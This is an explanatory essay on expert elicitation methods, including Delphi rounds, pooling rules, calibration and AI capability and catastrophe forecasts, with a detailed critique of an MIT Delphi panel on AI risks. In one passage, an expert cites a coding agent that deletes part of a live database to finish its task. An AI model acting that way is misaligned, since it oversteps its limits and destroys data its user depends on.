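# Expert elicitation and persistent expert disagreement in estimating AI capabilities and risks

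## How experts are asked for probabilities, and why AI questions depend on it

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for asking people who know a subject for probabilities or ranges that data cannot supply. The people who answer in a study are its panel. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that the judgments should be carefully reasoned and within the expert's own field. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, is among the oldest formal procedures; *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to a 1963 paper. Since then, organisers have run panels on many hazards too rare or too new for good statistics. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) mention civil aviation safety, the earthquake resistance of utility plants and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where expert judgments informed decisions from 1995 to 2018.

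Experts are usually asked for their judgement because a decision must be made before the evidence is in. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes elicitation as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive results. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, is stricter, and says organisers should use the best available research first and turn to elicitation only if that research is not enough to support a decision.

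AI fits this description rather well. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts because there is little data on actual harm that anyone can link directly to AI systems. Some of the existing data are also not public. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded after 11 weeks inside the developer Anthropic that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders have to rely on the judgment of the people who saw it.

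### What an expert hands over

Experts often describe risk in words rather than numbers. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in his personal capacity, on a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. One reader will take that to mean 5% and another 40%, and no later event could show which of them understood him. Morgan lists the inadequacy of purely verbal language among the main issues in the field, and Murray and colleagues object that a prediction using the word "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong. Elicitors therefore ask for numbers, which come in three forms.

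The simplest method is to ask experts for a single probability. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments. In the spring 2026 wave, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defines this as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 80% is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since there is only one twenty-first century. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*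 (2025) gives this standard reading, which comes from Bayesian statistics and implies that the expert should revise the number when new evidence arrives, such as the result of a new test on a model.

A single number doesn't show how uncertain an expert is about a quantity such as a date or a sum of money, so organisers ask for a range. LEAP's experts, assuming that the panel does come to agree, put a 25% probability on agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Murray and colleagues, who model attacks by hackers with AI help, ask for a best guess and a confidence interval for each part of the model: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how probable success is at each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. The step probabilities multiply, so an attack with three steps that each succeed half the time succeeds one time in eight. They then fit a curve to each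 expert's three numbers. For quantities with no natural ceiling, the mean of that curve is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the curve's two ends. If the curve for the number of attackers runs from 2 to 20 with its peak at 5, the mean is 7, which is higher than the best guess of 5 because of the curve's long upper tail.

The fullest answer is a probability distribution, in which the expert divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected such answers from 272 experts in 37 countries, who judged how severe the harm from each listed AI risk would be over five years under two scenarios. LEAP used the same form to ask how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On average, the experts put 35% on an effect comparable to electricity's, 24% on one comparable to agriculture's and 11% on one comparable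 to the rise of humans. A survey that asked only for the most likely outcome would not have shown that the two larger effects together received the same probability as the one comparable to electricity's.

### A question that time will settle, and one that it may not

LEAP's spring wave also asked forecasters to predict a capability, the longest task that an AI system will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR's "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation mostly pays skilled people to do its software tasks and times them, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the systems' success rate to the human time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. A three-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes a skilled person, and the AI system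 may need far less time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

Forecasters are still asked for their estimates because METR's years of measurements support more than one forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. With a little over eight months of 2026 remaining, a time horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.2 hours by the end of December at the slower rate and about 7.5 hours at the faster one. The data don't show which rate will hold, so forecasters have to use any expertise they have to choose between them. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's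 Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast.

The wording of a capability question matters nearly as much as the forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures Google and OpenAI have published on their internal use of AI to estimate that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment, and others might adjust differently, but that could not explain a gap between minutes and hours. A question about "the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time" therefore needs to specify which tasks. Even a named test can change while the forecasts are open. On 20 November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).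 The full title of the METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Unless a question fixes the version of the test, its organisers will have to decide which version counts.

Still, these problems can be fixed. Early in 2027 the organisers will be able to look up a figure and score every forecast against it. The question will then be resolved, meaning that its outcome is known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for an earlier set of forecasts about AI benchmarks.

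The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 has no trend line to extend, because no such catastrophe has happened, and its absence is weak evidence about the risk. Roughly four years have passed since ChatGPT brought chatbots to a mass public. If the probability of catastrophe had been 53% in each of those years, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none (0.47 to the fourth power is 0.049). By the usual 95% standard, then, the record rules out only yearly probabilities above 53%. Even this calculation treats the four years as repeated trials of the same thing, but the AI systems of 2050 will differ from those of 2023. Aviation is in a better position because engineers can at least count flight hours. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

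The risk forecasts also can't be checked while the answer is still useful. If the catastrophe happens, it will be too late to act on the forecast, and if it doesn't, no one can be sure until 2051.

When a question has no clear outcome, some organisers let the panel judge it, as LEAP does when it asks whether most panelists will agree that general intelligence exists. This works, but it changes what the number means. Someone who expects the panel to split 60 to 40 over whether a scenario has happened may answer "60%" to a question about the panel's vote without believing that the scenario has a 60% chance of happening. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to this kind of confusion in its first report, and the Institute revised the text.

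### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% probability and about ten happen, she is well calibrated at that level. If 25 happen, her probabilities were much too low. Ranges can be tested the same way. Of a hundred ranges that she called 90% certain, about ninety should contain the true value. If only sixty do, her ranges are too narrow. This overconfidence is another issue on Morgan's list. Memory can also distort probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure and overestimate the chance of another.

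A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Calibration can be measured only over many resolved questions, which is a problem for estimates of AI risk. Telling whether events of some kind have a 1% or a 5% chance would take at least a hundred of them, and even then the difference would be between about one occurrence and five, but a catastrophe by 2050 is a single event. Murray and colleagues sensibly gave their experts simple calibration exercises before the real questions, but such exercises have to use other questions with checkable answers.

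### Five experts and a catastrophe

The organisers of a hypothetical panel ask five experts, each in private, for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. They define a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

The spread is the distance between the experts' best estimates, and here the highest is 600 times the lowest. It is easily confused with within-expert uncertainty, which is the width of the range one expert gives for their own answer. The expert at 5% might consider anything from 0.5% to 20% defensible, while the expert at 60% might accept nothing below 50%. Either quantity can be large while the other is small. Two forecasters who expect time horizons of 3 to 4 hours and 10 to 12 hours are each fairly sure but disagree, whereas two who both say "somewhere between 2 and 12" agree but are very unsure. *Group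 elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, reports that working as a group reduced the spread but increased the experts' uncertainty. LEAP's dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 describe a typical panelist's uncertainty and don't show how far apart the panelists were.

The spread matters a great deal for decisions. If a regulator would impose a costly rule at any risk above 2%, three of the five experts fall on one side of that threshold and two on the other. Waiting a quarter of a century would help only modestly. The expert at 0.1% gives a 99.9% probability to nothing happening by 2051, and the expert at 60% gives it 40%. If nothing does happen, someone who had found the two equally credible should then favour the first by about 2.5 to 1. The same evidence would barely separate the expert at 1% from the expert at 5%, because they gave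 that outcome probabilities of 99% and 95%.

There are four views of what to do with such a panel:

- Let the five read one another's reasons and revise their answers, then report whatever disagreement is left.
- Compute one figure from the five answers, perhaps with more weight for experts who have done well on test questions.
- Give the decision maker all five answers side by side, because a blend may represent nobody's view of the world.
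- Decline to use the probabilities, because numbers with so little behind them should not steer policy.

All sides in this dispute have little evidence about how well the elicitation methods work. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical support for the recommendations on almost every choice an organiser has to make, even in medicine, where elicitation has a longer history. Participants at an AI workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted whether elicitation would suit knowledge so technical and new, and noted how few people understand both AI and the fields in which it might do harm. Elicitation can also take much of these experts' time, with a single one of Murray and colleagues' risk models requiring up to a month of part-time work from an expert.

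The four views differ on questions that evidence can at least help answer. If argument brings experts closer to agreement, more discussion should narrow the gap between 0.1% and 60%, and averaging the answers too early would be a mistake. A wide spread may also mean that evidence is missing, in which case a single combined figure hides the panel's most important result. It also matters whether people who forecast next year's time horizon well are more credible about 2050, since there is hardly any other track record to judge them by. The choice of panel members matters too. Five people whom the organisers met through a community built around AI risk, or five employees of the company whose model is under review, might have produced estimates that were much closer together, but it is far from clear what conclusions a small panel of that kind can support.

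## Exchanging reasons in rounds and reporting the disagreement that is left

Experts sometimes disagree only because they interpret the question differently or have different information. Of the five people who put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 anywhere from 0.1% to 60%, one may have counted only disasters that an AI system causes on its own, while another included a pandemic that a terrorist starts with an AI system's help. A third may know of a test result that the others have missed. A few weeks of written exchange can clear up both problems with fairly little effort, whereas averaging the answers on the first day would hide them.

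The better argument for exchanging reasons is that it makes the remaining disagreement more informative. First-round estimates could differ for almost any reason. But if an expert who estimates 60% has read the best case for 1% and has not changed the estimate after two chances to revise it, the decision maker learns that informed people who interpret the question the same way still disagree, and has a record of their reasons. People who favour the Delphi method think organisers should report this persistent disagreement as a finding.

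### Seven experts and a bombing campaign

*How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) reports that logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, developed the method in the early 1950s. In a RAND study published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer consulted four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, the seven had to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters.

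The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to a little over 2.

Dalkey's *Delphi* lists three features of the procedure: anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response. Anonymity means that the experts answer questionnaires separately and never learn who gave which answer. For the feedback, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons and invite each expert to revise. The group response is a summary figure, usually the median, which every member's answer helps to determine. Helmer and his co-author Theodore Gordon hoped that keeping people apart would weaken three influences that harm committees' judgments: persuasive speakers with bad arguments, reluctance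 to abandon a position taken in public, and pressure to agree with the majority.

The bombing question suited this treatment because it breaks into parts, such as the number of plants, the damage from one bomb and the share of bombs that miss, and an economist can use the engineer's figure for a part outside economics. The seven participants' estimates moved much closer together, but the attack never came, so nobody could check whether the final range was more accurate.

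### Asking the outliers for their reasons

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) then used the method to forecast the next fifty years of world history. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those who answered, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

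In the panel on scientific breakthroughs, for example, the experts first listed 49 inventions that the world needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each expert estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of a series of future periods. From these estimates, the organisers calculated the year by which that expert thought the invention had an even chance of existing. The organisers judged that the panel roughly agreed on ten items, told the panel so, and invited anyone who strongly differed to object. One of the ten was reliable weather forecasting, which the panel expected in more than 5 but less than 35 years.

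Gordon and Helmer picked 17 of the other 39 items as deserving more work. In the third round, they asked experts whose dates fell well before or after the rest to explain why. In the fourth, they sent the panel the majority's date and the minority's reasons. For instance, most of the panel expected chemical control of some hereditary defects by 2000, but a minority thought it would take longer or never happen. The minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, and so would first need a way to grow embryos outside the womb. The table gives the median year and the range of the middle half of the answers for two of the items.

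| Forecast | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide, accepted use of drugs that alter personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Both ranges shrank, from 51 and 66 years to 20. The objection about embryos is a good example of what the method can deliver, because a reader in 1964 could learn from it, but not from a median of 2000, to watch for progress in growing embryos outside the womb.

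The narrowing is harder to interpret. Gordon and Helmer had sharpened the wording between rounds, and in the last round they made clear that they were asking whether control of heredity would be feasible, not whether the public would accept it. They suspected that this explained some of the narrowing, and warned that the panel's membership had also changed. The median for personality drugs moved forward by 67 years in two rounds, a shift so large that many of the experts had probably answered a different question at first. Clearing up such misunderstandings is a modest success for the method.

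Experts can also change their estimates between rounds because of news. The experts on war estimated the probability of another major war within ten years in June 1963 and again in January 1964. Nobody who answered both times raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to events in those seven months. An organiser who saw only the two sets of estimates might have attributed it to the exchange of arguments.

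More worryingly, people may give way because keeping an outlying answer takes more effort. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which only respondents outside the middle half of the answers have to defend or reconsider their position. They can avoid writing a defence by moving their estimate a few years towards the median. Respondents already near the median may have poor reasons that nobody challenges. A fairer design would ask everyone for reasons, as many later organisers have done.

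In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that a wide spread of first-round estimates usually narrowed with every further round. Persuasion could explain this, but so could fatigue or deference. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) found that anonymous feedback improved the accuracy of group estimates more often than face-to-face discussion did. In *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended that organisers replace it with properly designed questionnaires and experiments, except possibly for informal use.

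### When to stop

Rounds take time, so organisers need a rule for ending them. Many stop when enough of the answers fall within a band they fixed beforehand. Others stop when the answers no longer change much between rounds, even if they are still far apart. Gordon and Helmer stopped after four questionnaires. Their population panel had forecast that growth would level off without famine, and they wrote that they doubted the panel would have stayed so optimistic if the experts had examined each other's reasons for another round or two.

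The choice of stopping rule matters most when a minority of experts holds a stable view. Suppose that after two rounds four of the five AI experts have settled at 3%, 4%, 5% and 8%, while the fifth is still at 60%. Under a rule that declares consensus once four of the five answers lie within a factor of three of each other, the organisers would announce agreement at around 5% and mention the 60% in a footnote, if at all. If they instead stopped because nobody had moved since the last round, they would report four experts near 5% and one at 60%, together with the arguments of both sides.

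Answers can also come within the band because an expert drops out. If the fifth expert gets tired of the questionnaires and leaves, the highest answer falls from 20 times the lowest to less than three times, although nobody has changed their mind. A panel split into two settled camps will never satisfy the rule, so the organisers must either keep pressing people who have nothing new to say or give up. Early users of Delphi came across such panels, in which the answers gathered around two separate values as if there were two schools of thought.

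In Linstone and Turoff's handbook *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed a way to measure how stable a panel's answers are. The organiser counts how many people chose each answer in two successive rounds, adds up the sizes of the changes in those counts, halves the total because each person who moves changes two counts, and divides by the size of the panel. A result under 15% counts as stable. If only one member of a panel of 20 moves, from "severe" to "substantial", the result is 1/20, or 5%. The measure can miss movement, since the counts stay the same when two members swap answers. But a panel split into two camps can pass the test as easily as one that agrees, so it is the better rule for anyone who wants to know what disagreement is left.

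### Looking for the strongest opposing views

In the same handbook, Turoff described the policy Delphi, a version of the method that doesn't aim for agreement. He thought that a policy question has no experts in the ordinary sense, only informed advocates and referees, and that a decision maker needs to hear the strongest opposing views. The organiser sets out the issue and the options, collects first positions, and then uses the later rounds to examine why people differ and how strong their reasons are. Participants rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility, so that someone who thinks a law would be excellent but could never pass isn't mistaken for an opponent.

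AI governance raises many questions of this type. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk, and their written comments contain opposing arguments that a policy Delphi could use. One expert argued that users should bear more responsibility for biased output than the developers of general-purpose AI, because if the law blames manufacturers for knife crime, they will end up making blunt knives. Another compared developers to social media platforms, where individuals share false stories but the platform is the best place to intervene. The experts also disagreed about the firms that supply computing power. One couldn't see how to hold these firms responsible without giving up privacy, and another replied in effect that they decide which models and bias checks their customers can get, and at what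 price.

The MIT team asked experts to rate responsibility and reported the medians. Turoff would have continued the argument, perhaps by asking the first expert whether the knife comparison still holds for a model that its maker can update every week, and the second what a developer should do about a harm that appears only after a customer has modified the model. The result would have been less tidy but probably more useful to someone drafting a liability law.

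The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a compromise between Delphi and ordinary discussion. Each expert first answers in private, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies in the range. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymised answers, and the group then talks openly about what the question means and what evidence each expert used. Afterwards each expert gives a second private answer. The experts don't have to agree, and the organisers usually take a plain average of the second answers.

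Before averaging the experts' ranges, the organisers convert them all to the same confidence level. For example, an expert might estimate 20 attackers and be 60% sure that the number is between 10 and 40. To turn this into a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 5 to 50. The adjustment is crude, but without it the same range from two experts could represent different levels of confidence.

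Open discussion brings back some of the risks that anonymity was meant to remove, such as a persuasive speaker winning others over with a bad argument. Giving the second answer privately helps, because experts can then disagree without doing so in front of colleagues. Organisers have used IDEA for panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks, where the meaning of a question can need as much explanation as the answer.

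### 272 experts and 24 risks

The MIT team, which included researchers from the University of Queensland, ran its three rounds in September, October and November 2025. It recruited experts through invitations from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals; nominations by other participants; a public self-nomination form; and professional networks. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk, which could include widely read preprints.

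The team invited 826 people from the database or after a nomination, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panelists, about four in ten panelists came through the public form or the networks. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

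Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, so about a fifth dropped out. More importantly, even fewer people answered each question, because experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. The number of raters ranged from 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret to 34 for environmental harm. The headline figure of 272 therefore overstates how many experts estimated any single probability of harm.

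The risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. For each group, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, first assuming that governments and companies add no new AI-specific protections ("business as usual") and then assuming that they add "pragmatic", cost-effective protections. Harm is "substantial" if it involves up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" if it involves up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible harms on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

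Experts could easily misunderstand this scale. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot with six experts and left a gap below it. More seriously, two experts may both give 20% to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks when one is thinking of an engineered pandemic and the other of a few very expensive computer worms. An expert on AI systems that perform worse for some groups asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Even after three rounds, some of the spread may come from different readings of the question.

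Between rounds, the team sent the experts histograms of the ratings, their anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments, some of them written by an AI system. Some experts clearly read this material. One raised their scores for the dangers of competition between developers after reading comments that traced other disasters to that competition. Another objected to the view, reported in an AI-written summary, that AI systems have no real goals. This expert wrote that a coding agent that deletes part of a live database to finish a task is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's, whatever one thinks about its inner life.

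Other experts kept their ratings and explained why. Where an expert gave no explanation, an unchanged rating is weaker evidence than the Delphi argument requires. The team had filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, which made leaving them unchanged the easiest option. We therefore can't tell from the data whether an expert weighed the opposing case and rejected it or just clicked through to the end.

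### Agreement on ratings, none required on severity

For vulnerability and responsibility, which the experts rated from 1 to 5, the team counted a group of ratings as consensus if at least 90% lay within one point of the median and more than 60% were on the median itself (the paper's supplement gives this second threshold as more than 50%). The panel reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", the top of the scale, but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

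Some of this contrast comes from the rule. A median of 5 on a five-point scale is possible only if more than half of the experts chose 5, so the supplement's version of the second condition is met automatically and the paper's version is nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't require this much agreement. The experts may well agree more about who is most exposed, but the gap between 81% and 14% exaggerates how much more.

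The team applied no consensus rule to severity, reasoning that each expert had given a whole distribution and that testing whether they picked the same level would discard the uncertainty in those distributions. That is a sound reason to reject this test, but it doesn't rule out others, such as reporting how many experts put less than 5% on catastrophe and how many put more than 50%.

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. The second column shows how many people claimed expertise, and the third gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, with its 95% confidence interval.

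| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | With pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%. With pragmatic protections, five did, including environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%. The team kept its description of those protections short to avoid steering people towards a particular policy, and concedes that experts may have imagined quite different protections.

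Adding the risks together would be a mistake because the categories overlap, and one disaster could count under several of them. If 18 independent events each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But if the catastrophes always occurred together, the chance of any would be no higher than that of the most likely one, about 22%. The team did not ask for the combined probability and warns readers not to infer a high one.

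One question did go to the whole panel, asking the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Some results differed from the severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth among the worries but twentieth by severity, perhaps because people think differently about risks outside their own field.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle, and others

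The experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, though their typical estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial". They disagreed more about AI welfare, misalignment (AI systems that act against human goals), dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, where people can start from past losses.

The team also separates empirical disagreement from normative disagreement. It regards disputes about vulnerability as largely empirical, since better data could in principle show who is exposed to a risk, and disputes about responsibility as largely normative. For example, whether a supplier of computing power should answer for harm that arises when many AI systems interact depends on how far back along a chain of causes one thinks blame should reach, which measurement cannot settle. Another Delphi round might help with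 an empirical dispute if someone has new evidence. The organisers can do little more for a normative dispute than set out the competing principles, much as Turoff proposed.

The distinction is useful, but some disputes in the comments fit neither side of it. Experts rated how vulnerable governments and regulators are to "governance failure", and one objected that regulators cause such failures rather than suffer from them. Data and moral argument would help little there, because the problem is the question itself. The ratings for AI welfare had a similar problem. The severity scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so the team told experts to adapt the human rights column, and several then said that their ratings reflected confusion over the framing. The team left this risk out of its main charts and cautioned that low ratings do not show that the experts thought it unimportant.

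### What a mean of 21.5% can hide

A mean estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could come from a panel in which everyone says roughly 20%, or from one in which 84 experts say 5% and 36 say 60%. A regulator who acts on any risk above 10% would follow nearly everyone on the first panel but overrule 70% of the second.

The published interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, does not exclude a split like that, because it describes how precisely the study estimates the mean and only indirectly reflects how far apart the experts are. If all 120 had answered between 15% and 30%, the interval could hardly have been wider than 20% to 23%. A panel of 84 at 5% and 36 at 60% would give about 17% to 26%, almost exactly the published interval. The experts therefore cannot have been clustered around 21.5%. This rough calculation assumes about 120 answers and an interval obtained by resampling the experts, but half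 as many answers would not change the conclusion. The interval doesn't show whether the experts formed two camps or a continuous range with a long upper tail, but the team has released its data, so others can check.

The team answers part of this objection in a footnote, where it writes that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". It uses 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and small changes in the scale could move some risks across that level. This is a good reply to someone who reads the 21.5% as a frequency, but a weaker one to someone who asks whose belief the number summarises, because perhaps nobody in a divided panel holds it.

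The paper's discussion also goes beyond the footnote, because it uses the mean as an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. It notes that many risk governance frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and concludes that much more action is needed. The paper lists the sharp disagreement over extreme outcomes several pages later, as its fifth limitation.

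The disagreement is even harder to find in the versions that most people will read. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary, leads with the 18 risks that "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the page of interactive charts, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". But each expert spread 100 points over all five levels and never had to choose one. A reader of that caption would conclude that about a fifth of the experts expect dangerous capabilities to end in catastrophe by 2030, but the figure is the average probability that the experts gave to that outcome.

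## Combining the answers and weighting experts by tested accuracy

A mean of 21.5% may be the best estimate available to someone who has to act, even if nobody believes that exact number. When one expert overestimates a risk and another underestimates it, their errors partly cancel in the average, but errors shared by the whole panel do not. Clemen (1989) reviewed the research in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complicated ones.

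For probabilities, part of the gain from averaging is guaranteed. The forecasts of the five experts who put an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% can each be penalised by the square of their distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it doesn't, the five penalties average 0.081, while the penalty for the panel's average forecast of 17.2% is 0.030. If it does, the figures are 0.736 and 0.685. The average forecast's penalty is lower by 0.051 either way. This margin is the variance of the five answers, so averaging gains most when the experts disagree most. The guarantee is only that the average forecast does better, on average, than an expert picked at random. Some experts will beat it, including the one at 0.1% if there is no catastrophe and the one at 60% if there is, but nobody knows yet which of them to pick.

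Many decisions also need a single probability. Suppose a regulator can spend $1 billion on a rule that would halve the risk of a $100 billion loss. The rule pays for itself if the risk is above 2%. A regulator who refuses to choose a probability will still either adopt the rule or not, and so will act as if the risk were above or below 2%. People who favour pooling would rather have the regulator choose the number openly.

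### Three rules for one panel

The simplest pooled estimate is the arithmetic mean, (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 60)/5 = 17.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%.

The third common rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five experts' odds are 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0000002, and its fifth root, the geometric mean, is 0.0457. Dividing 0.0457 by 1.0457 turns the odds back into a probability of 4.4%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that the most natural way to think about this rule may be as an average of the logarithms of the odds. These "log-odds" are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41, with a mean of −3.09.

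The rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers. The table shows how each pooled estimate changes if the lowest answer is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, or the highest is 90% instead of 60%.

| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer becomes 0.001% | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

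The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks that one of the five experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. They give 60% a one-in-five chance of being correct, which alone adds 12 percentage points to their overall probability, so a figure of 4.4% would contradict their beliefs. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this rule with a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The drawback of the arithmetic mean is that very low answers hardly affect it. In the panel of five, the two highest answers supply 93% of the total, and if further study led the expert at 0.1% to lower their answer to 0.001%, the mean would fall by only about 0.02 percentage points.

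The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members have all read the same evidence, each with some error. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the rule is exact when the experts' reports repeat the same evidence. The geometric mean correctly treats a move from 0.1% to 0.001% as a large change of mind. But this sensitivity to small probabilities makes the result fragile, because a single expert who answers 0% forces the pooled estimate to zero whatever the others think. The median protects against careless or tactical answers at both ends. But it would also stay at 5% if the two most worried experts both raised their estimates to 99%, a change that a decision maker might want to know about.

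For AI catastrophe, the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend. The experts appear to disagree about how the world works, and someone who can't tell which of them is right shouldn't let a very confident optimist's estimate cancel out a pessimist's. But all three figures are above the regulator's 2%, so the choice between them wouldn't change the decision here.

### Extremizing

A further adjustment, which forecasters call extremizing, pushes the pooled estimate further from even odds and towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two engineers each begin with even odds that a pump will fail this month. One listens to the bearings and the other tests the oil, and each finds a sign that is three times as likely in a failing pump as in a healthy one. Each therefore reports odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Any of the three rules would return 75%, but someone who had both findings would multiply the odds and get 9 to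 1, or 90%, if the two signs are independent. Multiplying the mean log-odds by 2 gives the same answer.

If both engineers had only heard the same noise in the bearings, 75% would have been right and the multiplier should have been 1. When two experts' evidence partly overlaps, the multiplier should be between 1 and 2.
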